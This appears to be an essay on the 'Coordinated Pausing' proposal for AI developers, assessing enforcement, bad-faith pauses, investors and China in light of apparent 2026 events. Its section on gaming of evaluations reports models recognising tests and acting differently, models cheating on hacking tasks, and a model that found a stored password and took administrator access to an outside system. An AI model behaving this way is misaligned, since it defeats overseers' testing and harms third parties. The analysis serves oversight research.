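Damages are an even weaker threat here than under a pausing agreement, because they normally compensate the injured party for what it lost. If B breaks a contract with A and C, A and C may lose customers and can try to estimate the loss. But an auditor loses almost nothing if B breaks their contract, so B may owe it almost nothing.

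Agreeing on a large sum in advance would not solve this, because almost any sum big enough to deter B would so far exceed the auditor's tiny loss that it would look like an unenforceable penalty. A and C have larger losses, but in this variant they have no contract with B. The developers could give rivals the right to sue under each audit contract, but that would recreate the promises between competitors that they had hired an auditor to avoid.

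The auditor could instead ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding B to continue. Its lack of financial loss helps here, because courts don't grant injunctions if damages would adequately protect the injured party, according to section 359 (reproduced by Open Casebook) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. The auditor can argue that money is no substitute for a pause, which seems a strong argument when the contract exists to prevent a catastrophe.

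Paying damages might not release B from the contract, either. Section 3389 of the California Civil Code allows a court to enforce a suitable contract even if the party in default is willing to pay the agreed damages. English law may also help, since courts grant injunctions against a threatened breach more widely than orders to perform a contract, according to a summary of contract law from Oxford University Press. A clause providing for an injunction can't bind the court, but may persuade it. It would therefore help the auditor if B promised "not to train" a similar model and both sides agreed in the contract that an injunction is the right remedy.

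Alaga and Schuett are probably too pessimistic about damages in this case, but an injunction is unreliable. The auditor would have to pay for a lawsuit against its own client and persuade a judge that the two models are similar. Meanwhile, B might finish its training run. B would also argue that the contract breaks antitrust law, a risk that Felstead identified, and a judge who agreed would not enforce it.

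Outside court, the auditor could refuse to test B's next model, or announce that B had ignored the pause. The announcement might embarrass B, but the voluntary variant relies on the same public pressure. The auditor also has to notice the breach, and a tester that sees only finished models could easily miss it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits cover the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and its safety decisions.

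The mutual auditor variant is therefore most likely to fail through a breach. The auditor is well placed to detect a danger and declare a pause, but B still largely decides whether to stop.

OpenAI's proposed capability limits leave a similar gap. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI explained neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

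### Who ends the pause

Under voluntary pausing, A and C each decide when to resume. If B never stopped, C will probably not wait long. Under a pausing agreement, the three companies decide together, and B and C could outvote A if the agreement requires only a simple majority. A mutual auditor would decide alone, but C may lose patience if it sees B ignore the auditor without consequences.

Under a pausing requirement, the regulator decides, with advice from the auditor. Early resumption seems the most likely failure. The law prohibits concealment and lets the regulator penalize breaches, and the regulator or a court can settle the dispute about similarity. But whoever permits resumption needs some discretion, and all three companies will press for permission to resume.

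The government may want that answer too. According to the Center for AI Safety, President Trump has said that he won't do anything to "stifle" AI and has called claims about its risks a "hoax". A regulator under such pressure could declare after a few weeks that A's model had reached the safety threshold, and few outsiders would know enough to object. One remedy is to require the regulator to publish its reasons and let the auditor publish its advice, with the dangerous details removed.

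### Pauses triggered in bad faith

The case assumes that A is honest. Alaga and Schuett fear that a leader might trigger a pause to delay its rivals, or a laggard to catch up. Neither gains automatically, because the developer that triggers the pause has to stop as well. If A is four months ahead of B and both lose three months, A is still four months ahead. The lead changes only when the pause delays one company more than the other:

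new lead = old lead + B's delay − A's delay

Suppose A triggers a three-month pause when it is about to spend a month on safety training, which the scheme allows during the investigation. The pause delays A by two months and B by three, so A's lead grows from four months to five. If B instead triggers the pause while waiting two months for a new data centre, B loses one month of training and A loses three, so A's lead shrinks to two months. In both examples, the company that triggers the pause gains from the timing, even though its test result could be genuine.

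Voluntary pausing gives neither company much opportunity, because rivals don't have to stop. No rival paused in response to the 2026 announcements, so a dishonest announcement presumably wouldn't have made them pause either. The other three variants allow both moves, at least if the law can compel rivals to pause.

Alaga and Schuett link the laggard's move to having several auditors, since the laggard could choose a strict one. Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators to companies would prevent that choice. But even with a single auditor, a laggard could deliberately train a model to have a dangerous capability and submit it for testing. The result would be accurate, so a second auditor would confirm it. The leader's best defence would be to dispute that its model is similar to the laggard's, as B does in the invented case.

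The proposed remedies only partly address this. Alaga and Schuett want developers to run evaluations transparently, so that other researchers can check that they serve a safety purpose. That might expose a rigged test, but not a model built to fail a fair test. Transparency also conflicts with their advice to keep parts of the tests secret, and publishing a biological-weapons test in detail could be dangerous. Showing the tests in confidence to other auditors or a regulator would be a reasonable compromise.

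Whistleblowing is more useful against a deliberately dangerous model, because its builders would know it was dangerous. Alaga and Schuett expect building one to involve several teams, which would make a leak likely. But a small team could perhaps do the extra training on a finished model, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

Embedded evaluators would at least give an employee someone to tell. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. But an employee can't easily expose an executive who reports a real failure on the most convenient day, because the executive has not lied to anyone.

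The cost of pausing may not deter developers much either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the announcement may explain little of the rise. Still, a public delay evidently doesn't have to hurt a company's share price.

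Suspicion of bad faith may be a bigger problem than bad faith. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders were sincere. AI Central reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also described the developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. If A leads the market, B can make the same accusation whenever A reports a failure and use it as a reason to keep training.

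Requiring the company that triggered a pause to resume last would discourage dishonest triggering, but it would also punish honest reports and make concealment more tempting. Letting B and C carry on if their own models pass the test that A's model failed would probably work better. A would then gain much less from a false trigger and face no extra penalty for an honest report.

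## How feasible the authors thought it was, and how the obstacles stand now

Bad-faith triggering is one of 13 problems that Alaga and Schuett raise with their own scheme. Five are harms the scheme might cause, and eight are obstacles to setting it up. They expect the scheme to fail if developers can't overcome five of these obstacles: antitrust law, weak enforcement, doubts about whether a released model is the one the auditor tested, gaming of evaluations, and safety research that also makes models more capable. The other three, which they consider less critical, are disagreement over evaluations, reluctant investors and intellectual property.

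### The ranking and the optimism

Alaga and Schuett rank voluntary pausing as the most feasible but least desirable variant. They think a pausing agreement and a mutual auditor are about equally feasible, and prefer the auditor. They think a law would be harder to get than an agreement, but they eventually want one. They are "cautiously optimistic" that the practical obstacles can be overcome.

It isn't clear which variant the authors' optimism applies to. Voluntary pausing is feasible mainly because it requires so little of anyone, and it has the weakest enforcement of the four. The authors doubt that developers would sign a pausing agreement, but they rate that variant as at least as feasible as the auditor variant they prefer.

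*Coordinated Pausing* names each obstacle and lists remedies that could help. This shows that no obstacle is hopeless, but not that developers will probably overcome all five. If, for illustration, developers had an independent 80% chance of overcoming each one, their chance of overcoming all five would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 90% each, it would be about 59%. The real chances would not be independent, because better tests would ease several problems at once, so the combined chance could be higher.

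Choosing a different variant helps with only some of the five obstacles. A legal duty to pause would remove the antitrust problem for the pauses it requires and make enforcement much easier. But under any variant, someone still has to check that the released model is the one that was tested, keep the tests hard to game, and decide what counts as safety research.

### Public attention and cloud providers

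Alaga and Schuett fear that public pressure will fade if pauses are rare. In 2026, pauses were not rare, and pressure grew. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic announced its November delay amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Tech Trenches mentions a protest of more than a hundred people and a coalition that declared Anthropic was not a safe lab.

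This is some evidence against the fear, but it comes from a year full of incidents, when attention is easiest to get. The pressure also concerned the companies' general conduct. Outsiders could not tell a particular rival to stop a particular training run, because they did not know about it. Meanwhile, 1,386 of the companies' own employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes pressure in the other direction, stating that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

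Alaga and Schuett mainly propose combining reputation, contracts and outside scrutiny, with legal powers for the cases that matter most. They also suggest an easier option, using cloud computing providers as enforcers. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, shows some of the difficulties with this option.

One obstacle is that the cloud providers compete with their customers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for infrastructure, and warned investors that the major cloud providers also offer their own AI models. A provider that could halt a customer's training run would often be halting a rival's, so it would have an obvious reason to interpret "similar model" broadly.

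Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion on terms that run into 2029. Under a smaller version of the deal that SpaceX disclosed earlier in the year, either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A supplier could use such a clause to pressure a customer, but 90 days is far too slow for an emergency.

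Most of Anthropic's contracts don't allow even that. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under deals it can't cancel. Adding a pausing clause would mean amending contracts that are already signed. The payment terms would help, however, because Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". They would lose little if a pause left their chips idle, provided the new clause kept the payments due.

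Cloud providers would probably be more useful for verifying a pause than for enforcing one. A provider can see how much computing power a customer is using, and could confirm to an auditor that a large training run had stopped. The auditor would need this confirmation from every provider the developer uses, and a developer with its own data centres would have to open them to inspection. But no developer would have to trust a competitor with the power to cut off its computing.

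### Whether the released model is the tested one

A pause triggered by tests is of little use if a developer can submit one model for testing and release another. Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions, hashes (the file fingerprints described under the mutual auditor), and a hidden watermark that further training would damage. They also hope that chips will one day run only models that an auditor has approved with a digital signature.

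These checks catch different things. A hash changes if anyone alters the file at all, so it would also flag a developer that had merely compressed the model to make it cheaper to run. Comparing answers to secret questions tolerates harmless changes like this, but may miss a narrow one. If the released model behaves differently on one question in 1,000, the chance that *n* randomly chosen questions all miss the difference is:

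(1 − 0.001)^*n*

With 500 questions, the auditor has about a 61% chance of noticing nothing. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 questions. A dangerous ability could easily be that narrow, so the auditor should concentrate its questions on dangerous subjects instead of sampling evenly.

Neither check detects changes in how the developer runs the model. Tech Trenches reports that on 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. It announced the change only in a notice inside the product, and kept the setting until 7 April. This would have made the tool weaker, if anything, but a developer could increase reasoning just as quietly. The model could then do more than it did in the tests, even though its weights, and therefore its hash, were the same. The best precaution is to run the tests with the strongest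 settings and tools the developer might offer.

Of the five potentially fatal obstacles, this one looks the most manageable. The remaining difficulties are mostly engineering and access, and evaluators with employee-level access could compare the tested and released versions directly. Internal use is harder to cover because a company can keep changing a model it never releases, so there is no clear point at which to test it.

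### Gaming of evaluations

Alaga and Schuett connect the gaming of evaluations with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Their remedies, such as secret questions and long tests, are aimed at a dishonest or careless developer that trains its model to pass the evaluations.

Since 2023, a different problem has become more prominent. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. A joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often this happened, and in one experimental run the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%.

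A tenfold rise is large, but a single run can't establish a general trend, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily do worse on it. Developers still take the problem seriously. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic wrote in a draft prospectus that models' possible awareness of evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Companies fill prospectuses with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the sentence proves little by itself, but this warning to investors is notable because Anthropic's safety policy depends on evaluations.

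Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but an unfamiliar question can still look like a test. Long, realistic tasks should do better because they resemble ordinary work. But they are slow and expensive, and coordinated pausing needs a result before training has gone much further.

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can make the result of an alignment evaluation completely misleading. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, so recognition matters only if the model then holds back. Coordinated pausing relies mainly on dangerous-capability evaluations, so it is less exposed to this problem than a scheme that relied on tests of behaviour. A false pass would still do more damage under coordinated pausing than in one company's private testing, because no other developer would receive a warning.

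Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR found that its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the resulting figures robust. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of hacking tasks, solving 40 properly, cheating on 20 and failing 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 60% if it counts as success, so whether it crosses a danger threshold of 50% depends on the scoring.

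| How the tester scores cheating | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40% | Below the threshold |
| By leaving those attempts out | 50% | At the threshold |
| As success | 60% | Above the threshold |

The model's behavior is the same in all three rows, but the scoring rule determines whether several companies have to stop work. A pausing agreement would need to specify this rule in advance, or the developers would argue about it after the first failure.

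The usual instinct is to treat cheating as failure, which is probably right for a test of weapons knowledge. It may be badly wrong for a test of hacking, because getting round the rules can demonstrate the ability being tested. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's incidents, in which an early version of a model was working on an impossible evaluation task. The model kept trying, found a stored password, and gained administrator access to a real outside organisation's system, but a test that recorded only whether it completed the task would have given it zero.

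The simplest improvement is for auditors to examine what the model did as well as its score, and for a serious finding in either to trigger a pause. This brings back some of the subjective judgement that developers dislike, but a purely mechanical threshold now looks less realistic than it did in 2023.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

During a pause, developers are supposed to make progress on safety but not on capabilities. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that some work advances both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model less likely to give harmful answers and also more useful. They suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work and setting a maximum acceptable gain in capability.

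The limit on computing power may be more practical than it sounds, because safety research currently uses so little computing power. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. A company in this position could cap safety work at 20% of its usual research computing and still give it more than three times as much as before. Large capability gains would be harder to achieve as long as the remaining computing power stayed idle or served customers.

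A limit on capability gains is harder to enforce because someone has to measure capability before and after the work, using the same evaluations that models and developers may be able to game. Someone also has to decide which gains matter. Better instruction-following might be harmless in a writing assistant but significant in a model that has just been found to have dangerous knowledge of weapons.

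Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, so much depends on how that research is defined. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities, and that its chief executive's essay mentions no log of which jobs used the model and no one who checks. The essay does suggest that an outside evaluator could decide instead. That seems the right solution for a coordinated pause too, since an evaluator who can see individual research projects can ask what each one is for.

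Staff are harder to divide between safety and capabilities work than computing jobs are. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others. These people know the most about making models more capable, which will probably also make them good at safety research. If they return to their old teams, they will take what they learn with them.

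This obstacle therefore looks unlikely to make a pause unworkable, but some capability gains will continue during one. A ban on all such gains would forbid much of the work the pause is meant to allow. The realistic aim is for safety to improve faster than capability while the pause lasts.

### Disagreement over evaluations

Alaga and Schuett don't think developers need to agree on one set of tests. Different tests may catch different dangers, and insisting on perfect agreement could put companies off the scheme. They worry only if the tests vary wildly or are self-serving.

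"Coordinated Pausing" probably underestimates the obstacle posed by the lack of a common standard for tests. Its reply works well for an individual pause, where each developer stops because of its own test. In a coordinated pause, a developer has to stop because of somebody else's test, and it will do so much more willingly if it accepts that test as valid. There was still no common standard in 2026, as the differences between companies' published thresholds show. A modest solution is for developers to agree on a small set of tests whose failure triggers a coordinated pause, and for each to run whatever other tests it likes for its own purposes.

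### What investors do when a company slows down

Alaga and Schuett expected some investors to threaten to withdraw funding from a developer that committed to pausing. They thought developers could overcome this because, if the leading ones coordinated, investors would have to keep funding them or accept lower returns from less capable companies. They also thought investors like to appear socially responsible.

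Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the worry. According to Hindustan Times, the company warned that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Wang and Soni report that the company said new models drive customers' use, and therefore its revenue, and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. NDTV Profit adds that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

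Under the SpaceXAI agreement, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, or roughly $4.3 billion over six weeks. It would owe this even if it paused training, but the sum isn't the cost of a six-week pause, because Anthropic could still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research.

Investors can't simply order Anthropic to resume after a pause. According to thezvi, the founders collectively control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Anthropic also doesn't depend on its investors to cover near-term expenses. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. But over several years it has to meet computing commitments that thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion, and it can do so only if revenue keeps growing.

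Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in early November investors challenged a proposed valuation of $1.5 trillion after revenue growth weakened and AI stocks fell. By contrast, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November* reports that existing investors had said slower model releases wouldn't hurt near-term earnings, because demand for the current products was strong. Existing shareholders have a reason to sound confident before a sale, so this is weak evidence, but the distinction makes sense because investors seem to care more about revenue than about the training schedule, and a short pause in training affects revenue only much later.

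Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October and still completed the largest initial public offering on record in November, raising $81 billion, according to WPXI. Its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day its chief executive announced the delay more prominently.

It is tempting to conclude that the market rewarded restraint, but several other things happened that day:

- Global share indexes run by MSCI added the company at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy.
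- Reports circulated about Anthropic research on the security of encryption, and investors speculated that November's revenue had beaten expectations. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investors' article, lists both alongside the index change.
- Other technology shares rose too. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean market report, gives a rise of 7.4% for Alphabet and suggests that some buyers wanted a bargain after Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

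Investors also knew about the delay in part already, because Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off the training run by more than a month. Another German article, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), concludes that outsiders can't tell which factor was decisive. The rise is decent evidence that announcing a six-week delay doesn't drive investors away, but it is almost no evidence that they liked the delay.

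Alaga and Schuett were therefore probably right to call this obstacle less critical, at least for pauses of a few weeks. That judgment doesn't necessarily apply to an open-ended pause triggered by a rival's test. Their main argument, that investors would have little choice, is also untested because the leading developers have never paused together.

### Trade secrets

The last of the less critical obstacles is that developers may not give auditors enough access. Alaga and Schuett suggested secure rooms for examining a model's weights, and noted that the EU's AI Act and the commitments developers had made at the White House might require outside audits anyway.

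This prediction has held up well. Companies that might once have refused now have outside evaluators in their offices, although the access has limits. In its November report on Anthropic, for example, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

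Trade secrets have turned out to be less of an obstacle to testing models than to warning other developers about them. Redactions matter more for coordinated pausing than evaluators' access does, because an evaluator may learn everything it needs about a dangerous model and still be unable to tell a rival developer enough to identify similar ones.

Outside testing can also create risks. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic blamed some of its 2026 incidents on an outside testing partner, which left internet access on although the instructions required it to be off. Auditors therefore need their own checks before starting a dangerous test.

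### Giving China time to catch up

Even a feasible scheme could do harm, and the objection with the most political force is that a pause by American developers would help Chinese ones. Alaga and Schuett thought this concern "overblown" for three reasons: American pauses would be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, US export controls limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and fear of repercussions from the Chinese Communist Party gave those companies less incentive to build frontier models.

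The last reason is much weaker now. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI. This is one chief executive's estimate, and he has long argued that democracies must stay ahead. But if it is roughly right, Chinese companies clearly have enough incentive to build very capable models. Export controls may have widened the gap, though Amodei's estimate doesn't show by how much.

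If American developers pause and Chinese developers continue, each month of pause shortens the American lead by a month. A six-week pause, about 1.4 months, would cut a six-month lead to 4.6 months and a 12-month lead to 10.6. Losing that much seems reasonable to deal with a serious danger, but developers in the scheme pause every time a model fails. Four six-week pauses in one year would total about five and a half months, nearly all of a six-month lead.

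This calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn from American models, for instance by training on their outputs, a pause would slow them too. The calculation also leaves out theft, which could eliminate a lead immediately. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to protect its models' weights. If developers use a pause to make theft much harder, they may protect more of their lead than they lose by pausing.

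Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws a different conclusion from the short American lead. He thinks that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead, so slowing down safely would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

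Lifland wants much more than coordinated pausing, but he identifies a weakness in Alaga and Schuett's reply. They say pauses will be short, but they would have developers resume when a safety threshold is met, not on a set date. If understanding a dangerous capability takes two years, developers must either pause for two years or resume without meeting the threshold.

Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, made a similar point about tools for slowing frontier AI development in a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier*: "This works only if it is done internationally". Amodei's September essay also envisaged agreements with rival governments. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he argued that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. This is plausible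 if both sides slow down. Alaga and Schuett's scheme has no way to bring in Chinese developers, so their reply to the China objection works well for occasional short pauses but poorly for long or frequent ones.

### False security

Another possible harm is that people will rely on coordinated pausing and neglect other precautions. Alaga and Schuett concede that the scheme is probably not enough on its own, but they doubt anyone would treat it as a complete solution, because people who work on AI governance generally agree that many measures are needed.

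The events of 2026 mostly support their view. After their pauses, companies added monitoring, invited evaluators and supported new laws, and few people argued that the pauses had made other measures unnecessary. A pause can still reassure people more than it should. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, the same month that the training run it was delaying had been due to start. Someone who only skimmed the headlines might think that Anthropic had stopped, when it had postponed one important stage of work on a future model.

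A passed test probably creates a more dangerous false sense of security than a pause does. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training, which it may not discover until after release, when they have already caused significant incidents. If all the developers expect to hear about any failure, silence starts to look like proof of safety. An auditor could reduce this risk by regularly reporting what it has and hasn't tested, so that developers don't assume an untested danger has been ruled out.

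### A sudden jump after the pause

Developers could also keep improving their methods during a pause, then apply all the improvements at once when it ends. For example, Alaga and Schuett write that companies restricted to small models might develop better training techniques and later combine them with full computing power, producing a leap in capability. To address this, Alaga and Schuett propose designing the restrictions to slow capabilities research itself, not just product releases.

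This conflicts with the authors' earlier doubt about whether developers should stop related research or only stop publishing it. To prevent a jump, the scheme would need to stop the research itself, which they hesitated to require.

The risk is greater now that AI systems do more of the research. According to Tech Trenches, METR thought the true speed-up at Anthropic could be between 1.3 and three times, and attributed around 80% of it to the company's own use of AI. If METR's central estimate of two is right, a pause that halved the company's rate of progress would only return it to its pace of a year earlier. An effective pause would have to cover research by AI systems as well as large training runs. The pauses of 2026 mostly didn't restrict smaller-scale research, so they don't show whether developers would accept such a broad pause.

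Resuming in stages would be a sensible safeguard. After a pause, developers could increase computing power gradually and repeat the failed tests at each step, so they would notice a jump in capabilities early. Alaga and Schuett suggest staged release for individual models, but not staged resumption.

### Warnings that people stop believing

The remaining harm, apart from dishonest triggering, is that people will take repeated warnings less seriously. Alaga and Schuett accept that their scheme might make this more likely. They reply that warnings can be justified even if existing models aren't catastrophically dangerous, because people need to prepare for the next generation of models.

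That is a fair defence of a general warning, but a coordinated pause depends on a more specific claim, that a particular model is too dangerous to continue with, and this claim will sometimes be wrong. Sceptics keep track of such warnings. The blog Tech Trenches, for example, lists warnings going back to 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, and observes that each of Anthropic's warnings this year came close to a product launch or a financing event. The blogger admits having no proof that the timing was deliberate.

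A successful pause can look like a false alarm, because if developers stop in time, fix the problem and resume, the public sees a frightening announcement followed by no harm. The incidents of 2026 probably made warnings more credible, because organisations suffered actual break-ins, but a pausing scheme that works as intended would prevent the harm that could confirm its warnings.

Confirming a failed test before notifying rivals would reduce false alarms. After each pause, developers could also publish what the model had done and how it had changed, leaving out dangerous details. They should admit when a pause turned out to be unnecessary. This would be embarrassing, and sceptics would quote it, but sceptics would have a better reason to ignore the next warning if developers never admitted a mistake.
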